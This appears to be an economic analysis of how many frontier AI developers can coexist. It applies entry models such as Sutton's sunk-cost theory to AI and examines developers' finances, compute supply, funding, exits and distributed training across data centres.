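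F also has to be sunk, meaning a firm can't recover it by leaving. Otherwise a rival could enter whenever the price rose above average cost, sell for a while and leave with its money. That threat would hold down even a lone supplier's price, and economists call such a market contestable. Suppose equipment lasts five years and a rival that leaves after one year recovers 80% of the remaining value. The formula in *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria* implies that the lone supplier can then set a price that covers 1.8 times its yearly equipment cost without attracting the rival. If the rival would recover nothing, the price can cover five times that cost.

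The idea inspired the deregulation of American airlines in the late 1970s, since an airline can move its planes to another route. But the established airlines kept the best airport slots and continued to dominate their hubs. An AI developer's chips are a bit like planes, because it can rent them out or use them for inference. But it can't recover the money spent on a training run, and the resulting model loses much of its value when a better one appears. This mixture of recoverable and sunk costs makes the square-root formula less precise. Vickers (1989), in *The Nature of Costs and the Number of Firms at Cournot Equilibrium*, showed that when fixed costs aren't sunk, a market can be stable with quite a wide range of numbers of firms.

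### When firms choose how much to spend

Developers choose how much to spend on training, and they spend more when they stand to gain more. John Sutton studied such spending, known as an endogenous sunk cost, in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (Sutton, 2007), first published in 1991. He wrote mainly about advertising, but the same mathematics applies to research.

Let a model of quality u cost F₀ × uᵇ to develop, and let all customers look for the most quality per dollar. If one developer offers quality u while its N − 1 rivals offer v, Cournot competition gives it

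S × [1 − (N − 1)/(1 + (N − 1)u/v)]²

before development costs. When u equals v this is S/N² again. Starting from there, a 1% improvement in quality raises the developer's earnings by 2(N − 1)²/N percent and its development cost by b percent. Developers keep improving their models until the extra earnings equal the extra cost:

2(N − 1)²/N × S/N² = b × F.

Free entry makes S/N² equal to F, so both cancel, and what remains rearranges to

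N + 1/N = 2 + b/2.

The limit on the number of developers does not depend on the size of the market. Suppose b is 3 and customers spend $150 billion. Three developers earn $16.7 billion each and spend $14.8 billion of it on quality. With a fourth, each would earn only $9.4 billion, while keeping up in quality would cost $14.1 billion. If the market doubles, the three developers double their spending to $29.6 billion each, and a fourth still could not enter profitably.

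| b | Cost of doubling quality | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as much | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 times | 2.6 |
| 3 | 8 times | 3.2 |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 6.9 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 11.9 |

A high b means steeply diminishing returns to spending. Because extra spending then adds little quality, developers stop raising their budgets early, and the revenue they would have spent competing on quality can support more firms.

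Sheldon describes a fuller version of the model that includes a separate setup cost. If this cost is low, many firms enter while the market is small and do no research. Once the market is large enough to make research profitable, research spending escalates and the number of firms can fall, as it did among early American car makers. AI could follow the same course. The number of developers early on would then be a poor guide to how many last.

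Whether the number of firms has a ceiling can depend on how strongly customers respond to firms' spending. *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria* includes a simpler model in which firms all charge the same fixed price and spend money to win market share, and a parameter g measures how strongly customers respond. When g is above 1, the number of firms approaches g/(g − 1) as the market grows, which is 2 when g is 2 and 11 when g is 1.1. When g is 1 or less, the number of firms keeps rising with the size of the market, because outspending rivals wins too few customers to justify the expense.

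### Scaling laws and the value of quality

AI researchers have measured something close to b in their scaling laws. These are the power laws used earlier to illustrate followers' costs, where halving a model's error took about a million times as much compute. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026), a study of AI and renewable energy, puts a power law of this kind into an economic model. In that model, reaching capability x takes compute of x to the power 1 + α, which has the same form as Sutton's cost of quality.

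But u in Sutton's model is quality as customers value it. If customers consider a model with half the errors twice as good, b is 20 and the market has room for about twelve developers. If halving the errors lets a model finish whole jobs it used to spoil, customers might value it a hundred times as much. A million times the compute then gives a hundred times the quality, so b is 3 and the market has room for about three developers. Both numbers are consistent with the same scaling law. In Gui and Dai's model, how far a developer pushes capability similarly depends on how fast willingness to pay rises relative to the energy that extra capability takes.

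Estimating b therefore requires commercial evidence. Published scaling laws relate compute to error, but there is much less data on how much more customers pay for a model that fails half as often. The extra value may be close to zero for routine questions and very large for long software projects, where one mistake can ruin a week of work.

### Separate lines of research

The ceiling also weakens when products differ, which Sutton took up in a later book, *Technology and Market Structure* (1998). According to Sheldon's account, heavy research spending concentrates an industry only if progress on one line of research takes customers away from the others. Sutton measured this with an index h, the largest product class's share of industry sales. In research-intensive industries, the leading firm's market share should be at least a constant times h. If the constant were 0.4, the leader would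 have at least 40% of an industry with a single product class, but at least 10% if the largest class made up a quarter of sales.

Many pharmaceutical companies coexist despite heavy research spending, because a better heart drug wins no cancer patients. General-purpose AI seems less able to support many firms, because one training run can improve a model at coding, law and biology together, letting a leader challenge rivals in all three. Developers that specialise would need customers who value something the general model lacks, such as private data or a particular manner.

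### Tests in other industries

Sutton tested his 1991 theory on twenty food and drink markets in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, comparing the same product in national markets of different sizes. Larger markets could be much less concentrated for products with little advertising, such as salt and sugar. But the leading firms in heavily advertised products, such as soft drinks and breakfast cereals, kept large shares even in the largest countries.

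Supermarkets provide cleaner evidence because they sell in many local markets within one country. Ellickson's *Does Sutton Apply to Supermarkets?* used the locations of stores and warehouses to divide nearly all of the United States into 51 separate markets. Four to six firms made most of the sales in each market, regardless of its size. Larger markets had more firms, but the additional ones ran low-quality stores. This resembles an AI frontier with a few leaders and many cheaper followers, and it suggests that the total number of AI developers can grow without an increase in the number of leaders.

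Research-intensive industries have mostly followed the theory too. In British manufacturing, Symeonidis found that larger markets were less concentrated where sunk costs were outside firms' control, but that this relationship did not hold where advertising or research spending was high. Tougher price competition raised concentration in both groups of industries. *Innovation and Market Structure* reports strong support in the chemical industry for the theories in both of Sutton's books.

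Genetically modified seed companies are closer to AI developers in how much they spend on research. From 1996 to 2000, American biotechnology companies spent 71.4% of their sales on research, against 10.5% in drugs and medicines, according to Sheldon. From 1998, six firms ran over 80% of the American trials of modified crops. In *R&D Concentration in Soybean and Cotton Markets*, Anderson and Sheldon (2024) used applications for field trials to test the mechanism, and found that firms responded to larger markets by spending more on research. Some of the concentration instead came from firms buying each other, because making a modified crop required genes, techniques and plant varieties that different companies owned.

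All of these tests concern a lower limit on concentration, and an industry can be much more concentrated than that limit. They are fairly good evidence that growth alone won't lead to a large number of firms at the AI frontier, but they can't show whether there will be three developers or six.

### Doctors, plumbers and tyre dealers

The square-root formula fits the data less well. It implies that a market needs total spending of N² × F to support N firms, or N × F per firm. The number of customers per firm would therefore have to double when a second firm enters, then rise by 50%, 33% and 25% with the third, fourth and fifth.

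Bresnahan and Reiss (1991), in *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets*, estimated how many people a town needed before another firm in a trade could break even. They studied five trades in 202 isolated American towns, counting the firms in telephone books and trade lists and visiting some of the towns to check. A town needed about 500 people for its first druggist or tyre dealer and 700 to 900 for its first doctor or dentist. The table gives the increase in customers per firm with each entrant, assuming all firms have the same fixed costs.

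| Firms in town | Square-root formula | Doctors | Dentists | Druggists | Plumbers | Tyre dealers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 2.00 | 1.56 | 1.51 | 1.68 | 0.99 | 1.32 |
| From 2 to 3 | 1.50 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.55 | 0.99 | 1.24 |
| From 3 to 4 | 1.33 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.16 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| From 4 to 5 | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.11 |

By the fourth firm most ratios are close to 1, so a town twice as large has about twice as many dentists. Margins apparently fall with the second and third firm and then stop falling. Ellison reads the main estimates as showing that the second firm cuts profit per customer by 40–50%, except among plumbers. The estimates in the table imply a smaller cut of about 24–40%, so some of the apparent effect of competition may come from latecomers having higher costs. Grant, Kesternich and colleagues add in *Market Size and Competition* that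 these ratios don't consistently track the strength of competition, even in the standard model.

If AI margins also stopped falling at three firms and stayed at a third of the price, the $150 billion market would support five developers with fixed costs of $10 billion each, or fifty with fixed costs of $1 billion each. The square-root formula gives four and twelve, so it may underestimate how many developers of cheaper models could coexist. The result is harder to apply to the frontier, where developers may spend much more on quality as the market grows. A dentist in a large town doesn't spend a hundred times as much on quality as one in a small town.

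### Large airliners and leading-edge chips

Boeing, McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed and Airbus all sold large airliners in the late 1970s. Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas had each developed a three-engined wide-body jet for much the same routes. Lockheed built 250 of its TriStars, about half the number it needed to break even, and stopped making airliners in the 1980s. Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. The number of airline passengers grew roughly tenfold between the mid-1970s and 2019, while the number of makers of large airliners fell from four to two.

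The number of leading-edge chip manufacturers fell even more. In the early 2000s, more than twenty companies could make chips with the most advanced process. GlobalFoundries gave up on the 7-nanometre generation in 2018, which left TSMC, Samsung and Intel at the leading edge. World chip sales rose from about $139 billion in 2001 to about $630 billion in 2024. If fixed costs had stayed constant, the number of manufacturers would have roughly doubled under the square-root formula. But fixed costs rose, because a leading-edge factory now costs around $20 billion and each new generation requires years of process research.

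Both industries look much more like Sutton's model than the simple one, though state support and the separation of design from manufacturing can soften the result. European governments lent Airbus money to develop its aircraft, and the Chinese state backed COMAC, whose C919 began carrying passengers in 2023. A government that wants its own supplier can sustain a firm that the market wouldn't support. In chips, companies such as AMD stopped running factories but kept designing processors, which TSMC now makes for them. Many chip designers still compete, but they have come to depend on very few manufacturers. Application companies could depend on a few frontier models in the same way.

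These are cases that economists cite because concentration rose so far, so they are a poor guide to how often it happens.

### Where AI departs from the models

In both models, firms are identical and must break even. AI developers are very unequal, and several rely on investors' money or a parent company's other profits. While that money lasts, there can be more developers than the formulas allow, so a 2026 count is weak evidence against either formula. Inequality also affects which firms leave. In the models with unequal firms in *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria*, a leader that becomes more efficient sells more, and the number of marginal firms falls.

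Sutton's ceiling depends on quality being mainly a fixed cost, but the way developers pay for quality is changing. Reasoning models improve their answers by using more compute on each question, which adds to the cost of every sale. A small developer can buy that kind of quality in proportion to its revenue, which reduces its disadvantage against a large one. The trade-off Epoch AI describes also helps smaller developers, since a developer with a smaller training budget can make up some of the difference with inference. Its answers will cost more, though, which hurts most in markets where customers care about price.

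If better methods halve the cost of any given quality for everybody, developers put the savings into better models and the number of firms stays the same, because F₀ cancels out of Sutton's formula along with S. Goldstein and Salib rely on falling costs to let new developers in, but a fall that the leaders share equally wouldn't do that at the frontier. More firms could fit if followers paid less than leaders for the same quality, for instance by copying published methods or training on a leader's outputs. Sutton's model excludes such copying, because every firm in it pays the same price for the same quality.

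## Whether the cost of staying at the frontier outruns revenue

In 2024 Korinek and Vipra left open whether the cost of a frontier model would grow faster than the market for it. If it does, fewer and fewer developers will be able to afford one. Two years later, financial results are available to check this for two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. In October 2026 Anthropic filed a registration statement, the disclosure US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. The press reports OpenAI's results from documents the company gives investors.

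### Which costs are fixed

The final training run is a small part of what a new model costs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024. Of that, 9.6% was spent on the final training runs of released models, and the rest on smaller trial runs, synthetic training data and unreleased models.

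Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), had to disclose their R&D compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated how many calculations went into each published model and priced them at assumed chip rents. By this estimate, published models accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The MiniMax figure depends on a guess about one video model, and it drops to about 12% if MiniMax's video models are excluded.

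Experiments are a fixed and sunk cost, like the final training run. Salaries are only partly fixed, because a research team costs the same however many people use the model, while spending on sales and support staff grows with the number of customers. Inference costs rise with use, but long contracts make part of them effectively fixed, because a developer that reserves chips years ahead often has to pay for them even if it has too few customers to use them.

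Counting the experiments changes one of the sums in the case for many developers. Goldstein and Salib found room for two developers because they put OpenAI's costs at $6 billion, less than half of its expected revenue of $13 billion for 2025. But according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute that year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides OpenAI's compute about evenly between R&D and inference. On those figures OpenAI's revenue didn't cover its own compute, and a second developer sharing the same customers would have added another $8 billion. (Much of that R&D prepared models that earned their money in 2026, so one bad year doesn't prove that the business can't work.)

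Epoch AI also broke down the spending of three developers as far as their disclosures and press reports allowed.

| Share of spending | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, Jan–Sept 2025 | Z.ai, Jan–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff and other | 30% | 43% | 38% |
| **Revenue per dollar spent** | 46 cents | 17 cents | 9 cents |

The figures in the Anthropic column predate the company's filing, which shows higher total spending but about the same spending on compute. The bottom row is some evidence against the expectation that cheap followers will multiply. MiniMax and Z.ai spent a small fraction of what Anthropic did, but their revenue covered a smaller share of their spending.

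### Revenue against compute

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) left out the third quarter, which an amendment added a week later. The 2026 figures below come from Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment research page that draws on the amendment. The 2025 figures come from *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). The compute figures for the first two quarters are calculated from Sacra's nine-month total and its second-quarter ratio.

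| Anthropic | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6bn | $7.3bn | $0.63 |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | $1.40 |
| Apr–June 2026 | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | $2.08 |
| July–Sept 2026 | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | $1.72 |

Anthropic's revenue grew faster than its compute bill over the first nine months of 2026. Revenue was 13 times what it had been a year earlier, while the compute bill was 4.3 times as large.

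Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the previous one. Anthropic blamed compute bought at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts, and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, its margin was 15%, down from 19%. Lower prices and discounts also took about $600 million off its revenue growth. Competition therefore raised Anthropic's compute costs and lowered the prices it could charge.

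OpenAI, by contrast, lost $10.9 billion on third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, excluding $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. In the second quarter it lost $10.1 billion on much lower revenue, so its margin improved from −150% to −109%. On the same basis, OpenAI spent $2.09 for each dollar of revenue and Anthropic spent 85 cents.

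OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled in a year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, has testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, also about triple the year before. Revenue has therefore kept pace with compute spending, at roughly 80 cents per dollar of compute in both years. If the flat run rate that Forlini described for October and November continues, revenue will start to fall behind compute spending.

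An accounting difference makes Anthropic's revenue look larger. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that when Amazon, Microsoft or Google resells Claude, Anthropic books the full price as revenue and the reseller's cut as a marketing cost. This makes its revenue hard to compare with OpenAI's but doesn't change its operating result.

Rising costs haven't yet outrun revenue at either company. It's hard to tell whether the same is true of a third or fourth developer, because Google, Meta and SpaceX don't publish separate accounts for their frontier models.

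### Reconciling Anthropic's commitments

Press reports have put Anthropic's long-term spending commitments at $518 billion, $800 billion and $900 billion. The figures probably differ mostly because they are from different dates.

The $518 billion figure comes from a confidential draft of the registration statement, which Reuters saw in September. Almazora lists six partners: $161.2 billion for equipment leases connected with the chip designer Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, up to $84.5 billion for xAI, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and about $20 billion for the chip maker AMD. Anthropic must pay about 80% of the total, or $414 billion, regardless of how much compute it uses.

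Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the public version of 26 October as showing "roughly $800b". An amendment a week later gave $895.4 billion, including contracts signed after 30 September and leases that hadn't begun, and another on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion. The minimum owed to Google had grown by only about $10 billion since the draft, so most of the increase must come from other deals, including leases for data centres dedicated to Anthropic.

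These totals mix firm and optional spending. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is in deals that Anthropic or a supplier can end, or that depend on conditions, leaving about $680 billion in firmer obligations. The total also excludes contracts without a fixed price, which could add $150–175 billion.

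The burden looks more manageable when spread over time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion in the period to the end of 2030, an average of $106 billion a year. Anthropic's costs other than compute, on the adjusted basis, ran at about $18.5 billion a year in the third quarter. If they stay there, Anthropic needs about $89 billion of revenue to break even over the coming year, 10% more than its October run rate of $81 billion. This estimate is rough because Anthropic will surely hire more people and sign more contracts.

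OpenAI's commitments, which Parekh put at about $750 billion, are 15 times its annualised revenue. Anthropic's are 11 times.

Amodei has said that a developer that reserves too little compute loses customers to rivals, while one that reserves too much may be unable to pay for it. In December 2025, he said that Anthropic plans around a growth forecast near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten.

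### The ratio to watch

The most informative ratio for a single developer is revenue left after inference costs, divided by R&D spending, including researchers' pay. If the ratio is below one, customers aren't covering the full cost of developing the next model, and someone else is funding the rest. Anthropic's accounts combine R&D compute with inference, so revenue per dollar of compute has to serve as a substitute.

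The existing figures for this ratio are for the strongest companies at the frontier. Figures for the weakest would be more useful for judging how many developers can last, since whether the count falls next depends on whether that company can stay.

A cruder check compares the whole market with one developer's fixed cost. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined third-quarter revenue, annualized, is $108 billion. If OpenAI again devotes half of its compute to R&D, its fixed cost is at least $25 billion, and the square-root formula gives about two developers. That number would be higher if the market included Google's AI revenue, and lower if the fixed cost included researchers' salaries.

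### A finite supply of chips

Some developers may be unable to buy enough chips even if they have plenty of revenue. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) together used less than half.

OpenAI had disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch used chip specifications and an assumed mix of chip generations to convert this into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (one is the computing output of a single Nvidia H100 chip), then checked the result against OpenAI's reported cloud bill. It estimated the world total from chip sales, which came to about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and allowed for installation time. A three-month delay leaves 16 million in operation and a six-month delay leaves 12 million,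 which accounts for most of the 10% to 15% range for OpenAI's share.

Google and Meta are harder to estimate because they also use their chips for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers. Epoch's first guess gave their frontier labs half of each company's compute. Its newer estimates from September have wide margins:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, Dec 2025 | 90% interval |
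|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

They add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of the world total with the shorter delay and 51% with the longer one, so their share is likely but not certain to be under half.

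Epoch then supposed that the top two start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples. Their share grows by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

The share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. It would reach 100% after 5.6 years, so the trend has to stop before then. If all five developers grew that fast from 38%, they would reach 100% in a little over three years.

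The effect on the number of developers depends on how much compute a company needs to stay at the frontier. Suppose it needs a third of what each of the top two has, which is about the ratio of xAI's compute to OpenAI's in the table above.

| Share of the top two together | Compute each developer needs | Most developers that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.3% of the world total | 26 |
| 40% | 6.7% | 11 |
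| 80% | 13.3% | 3 |

These are upper limits, since they leave no chips for anything else. The calculation doesn't include revenue. If customers doubled their spending on AI tomorrow, chip factories couldn't double their output within the year, so developers would bid against each other for the same chips, and much of the extra money would go to the chips' owners. Epoch reports that hourly chip rental prices had already risen by about 30% in 2026, and it thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely cause. In the entry formulas, this means the fixed cost rises with the market.

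The assumption of one third could easily be wrong. MiniMax spent less than 3% as much as OpenAI on R&D compute in overlapping periods, and stayed within months of the leaders. If 3% were enough, even the bottom row would leave room for 18 developers. Higher prices can also increase supply after a few years. But Epoch notes that yearly spending on AI chips and data centres is already close to $1 trillion. Once the leaders use most of the supply, that spending would have to more than double every year for them to keep quadrupling their compute. More likely, their compute will grow only as fast as the total supply, and their shares of it will stabilise.

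### Who pays when customers don't

Parent companies are the steadiest source of money. Google can fund Gemini from its advertising business. Epoch AI estimates that Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This funding is limited too, because investment in AI already takes up most of these companies' operating profits.

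Investors have paid for much of the rest, though they have covered less of Anthropic's spending than its headline losses suggest. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, so customers had covered nearly all of its spending. In November it raised about another $79 billion by selling shares at the price announced in Anthropic (2026). OpenAI is losing over $10 billion a quarter and depends on investors far more than Anthropic does.

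Suppliers have also become investors. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom and three other companies from the chip industry were to buy $26 billion of shares in a placement planned alongside Anthropic's public offering, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes notes that let Anthropic cover chip rent by adding to a debt, with the 9% interest compounding rather than being paid in cash. A debt at that rate doubles in about eight years. Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Suppliers that finance their customers can keep more developers in business than the market would, but they can also stop providing the money.

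States that fund AI developers mostly do so as shareholders. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026, and Sacra lists Abu Dhabi's MGX and Temasek, which Singapore also owns, among the other investors. These funds want a return, so their money isn't a subsidy in the way that European loans to Airbus were. Funding from local governments in China is closer to a subsidy. State-backed funds in Hangzhou put about $140 million into Zhipu in March 2025, nearly half of what the company spent in the first six months of that year. That would keep a follower in business for a few months, but it is tiny compared with OpenAI's compute budget.

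### Exits and entries

Three well-funded start-ups stopped competing at the frontier in 2024, and each time a large technology company hired the key staff and paid for a licence instead of buying the start-up. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's employees in March and reportedly paid about $650 million. In June, Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and much of his team. Adept said that building its own models would have meant devoting much of its attention to fundraising. In August, Google rehired Character.AI's founders in a deal reported at $2.7 billion, and Character.AI turned to models made by other developers.

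The sums fit the account of fixed costs. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023, a very large amount for a start-up, but that would have paid for only about three months of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. It would have paid for all of OpenAI's final training runs that year more than twice over, so the cost of experiments made the frontier unaffordable.

xAI lasted longer. It entered in 2023, built some of the largest data centres in the world, and in February 2026 became part of SpaceX, which now rents some of those chips to Anthropic. Whether this counts as an exit is debatable, since SpaceX still trains Grok and is expanding its newer data centre. But xAI no longer has to survive on its own revenue.

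Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed in April 2025, and the company responded with a new lab and very large pay offers. By late 2026 its Muse Wonder model ranked near the top in user votes. Meta could do this because it owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute, more than OpenAI rented.

Which companies are at the frontier has therefore changed more than how many there are. Since 2024, independent American start-ups have tended to leave the frontier or become part of a larger company, while new or returning competitors have come from China and from companies that profit from other businesses. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only frontier developers in the United States that still depend mainly on selling AI.

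### Whether a bust would leave fewer developers

All this spending depends on investors and lenders continuing to fund it. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a bust like those in the railway industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

American railways are a good precedent. They built far ahead of demand, and after the panic of 1893 companies owning about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt. J. P. Morgan and other bankers merged many of them, and by 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the mileage. In AI, a loss of investor confidence would hurt OpenAI much more than Google, which could keep funding training from its own profits and buy whatever came up for sale.

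The case against starts from the telecoms bust of 2001. Network companies had laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed, and the collapse in the price of capacity later helped businesses such as YouTube and Netflix. Developers mostly rent their chips, so a glut of chips would cut their largest cost. Newcomers would gain the most, because the leaders have committed to paying today's prices for years. Open-weight models would remain available even if their developers failed. If every leader cut its training budget at once, none would need to fall behind. In Sutton's model, a smaller market leads firms to spend less on quality, and the number of firms stays the same.

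The telecoms bust also fits Wheeler's argument, since the network owners themselves merged, with AT&T and MCI both selling to rivals in 2005. Cheap capacity mainly helped the companies that used the networks. A frontier developer rents its equipment, as those users did, but its long contracts give it obligations more like an owner's. A bust would therefore probably reduce the number of developers at the frontier while making it cheaper to start a company behind it. Those newcomers would have less time to benefit than newcomers did after 2001, because AI chips become outdated within a few years, whereas fibre stays useful for decades.

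## What large data centres gain from putting chips in one place

A developer with all its chips on one campus has traditionally had an advantage in training over a developer with the same number of chips spread across twenty cities. If that is still true, and only a few companies can build the largest campuses, site size could limit the number of frontier developers even when others have enough money for chips.

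### Why training keeps chips close together

Training a large model takes hundreds of thousands of steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text and calculate how to change every parameter so that the model predicts that text better. The simplest way to split this work between sites is data parallelism, in which each site holds a full copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The sites must then combine their updates before any can start the next step, and each set of updates is as large as the model.

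A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, produces 2 terabytes (16 terabits) of updates, which take 16 seconds to send over a link that carries 1 terabit per second. If the computing for one step takes 5 seconds, the chips are idle 76% of the time. A link 100 times as fast cuts the wait to 0.16 seconds, so the chips are idle 3% of the time. Synchronising once every 100 steps over the original link also reduces idle time to 3%, because the chips compute for 500 seconds and then wait for 16.

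Distance adds a delay that extra bandwidth can't remove. Light in optical fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so a round trip over 1,000 km takes at least 10 milliseconds. One round trip adds little to a training step that takes 5 seconds. But a frontier model is too big for one chip, so chips must also split the work within each copy of the model, and some methods of splitting it require several exchanges between chips in every layer. With 100 layers and four exchanges per layer, round trips of 1,000 km would add 4 seconds to the same step.

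*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta sorts its traffic by distance. The most demanding exchanges stay inside one zone of a building. Only data parallelism sends traffic between buildings, and that traffic is about 11% of the total. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building, and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 chips across several buildings.

### Training across several sites

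Llama 4 is the largest multi-site training run with public details, but the buildings it used were fairly close together. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* reports that Google has also trained Gemini models across several sites. Runs over longer distances have used far fewer chips. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips, half in Chicago and half 1,000 km away in Virginia, at over 96% of single-site speed.

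Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a much bigger case, in which 23 data centres in the eastern United States draw 10 gigawatts in total and together train a model of 72 trillion parameters. A 4,800 km loop of fibre would connect them at 6,000 terabits per second. Each training step would take about 4.8 seconds of computing and 0.22 seconds of synchronising, so synchronising would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of constructing the data centres, so a company that could afford to build them could also afford to spread them out.

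A poorer company needs a method that works over ordinary links. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps and then sends only the net change. A coordinator averages the changes, updates the shared model and sends it back. A successor, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces while training continues, and uses 4 bits per number instead of 16 or 32. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated a 1,000 km fibre and found that 5-bit updates tripled the number of values it could carry. However, the paper used a tiny model to test how much precision training needs.

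*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets sites train without waiting for each other. A coordinator merges updates from whichever groups of chips are ready. This also reduces the time lost to breakdowns, which are a disadvantage of very large synchronised runs. If each of 1.2 million chips fails once a year, one fails every 26 seconds on average. In the paper's simulations, a conventional run that could continue with fewer chips after a failure did useful work 58% of the time, compared with 88% for eight decoupled groups. Google used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2–5 gigabits per second (Douillard, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*).

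It's less clear how much quality these methods lose. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) interprets earlier tests of DiLoCo as showing that splitting a run eight ways is like losing a third of the compute. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites the same research to show that DiLoCo can beat ordinary training in some settings and does relatively better with larger models. In Google's newer tests, models trained in eight decoupled groups averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. But benchmarks may not be sensitive enough to settle the question, because under the power law used earlier for illustration, losing a third of the compute raises a model's error by only 2%, which would lower a score of 64.4% to about 63.7%.

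*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports that a small experiment across three supercomputers reached a perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely options for the next token) of 34.7, worse than the 28.2 from training at one site. Li and colleagues say Meta considers only methods that leave the result of training unchanged, because approximations would make debugging harder for its researchers. So for now, low-communication methods are promising but unproven at the frontier, and the developers who can train across sites are mostly those who can pay for very fast links.

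In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs by groups pooling chips over the public internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of a frontier run. The compute used in these runs was growing about 20-fold a year, but Epoch AI doubted that the groups could gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

### Work that can be done anywhere

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across data centres. Most of the chip time goes to generating the model's attempts at each problem, and the chips doing this don't need to communicate with each other. They need updated model weights only occasionally, and weights that are two to five steps old are often good enough. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a system with its training chips in one data centre and the chips that generate attempts in another. At first, each generating chip waited 7.8 seconds for new weights in a 68-second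 step. When the software was changed to send each update between the data centres only once and then copy it locally, only the first two generating chips had to wait, for 2.5 seconds.

Inference has the least need for a giant site, because a small group of chips can answer a question alone. Using many sites also puts chips closer to users, which slightly reduces delay.

Only some of a developer's compute benefits much from being in one place. Final training runs gain the most from a single site, and combining the earlier estimates for OpenAI from 2024 and 2025 suggests that these runs used only about 5% of its compute. A developer still needs a large, well-connected block of chips for them, but it can put nearly everything else wherever it finds power.

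### Power and the clustering of data centres

Northern Virginia had nearly 300 data centres in 2024, with a combined peak capacity of 5 gigawatts. Competing companies build there because the region already has fibre, substations, a utility used to very large customers, and electricians and builders who have built data centres before. These advantages are external economies because a new data centre can use them whoever owns it.

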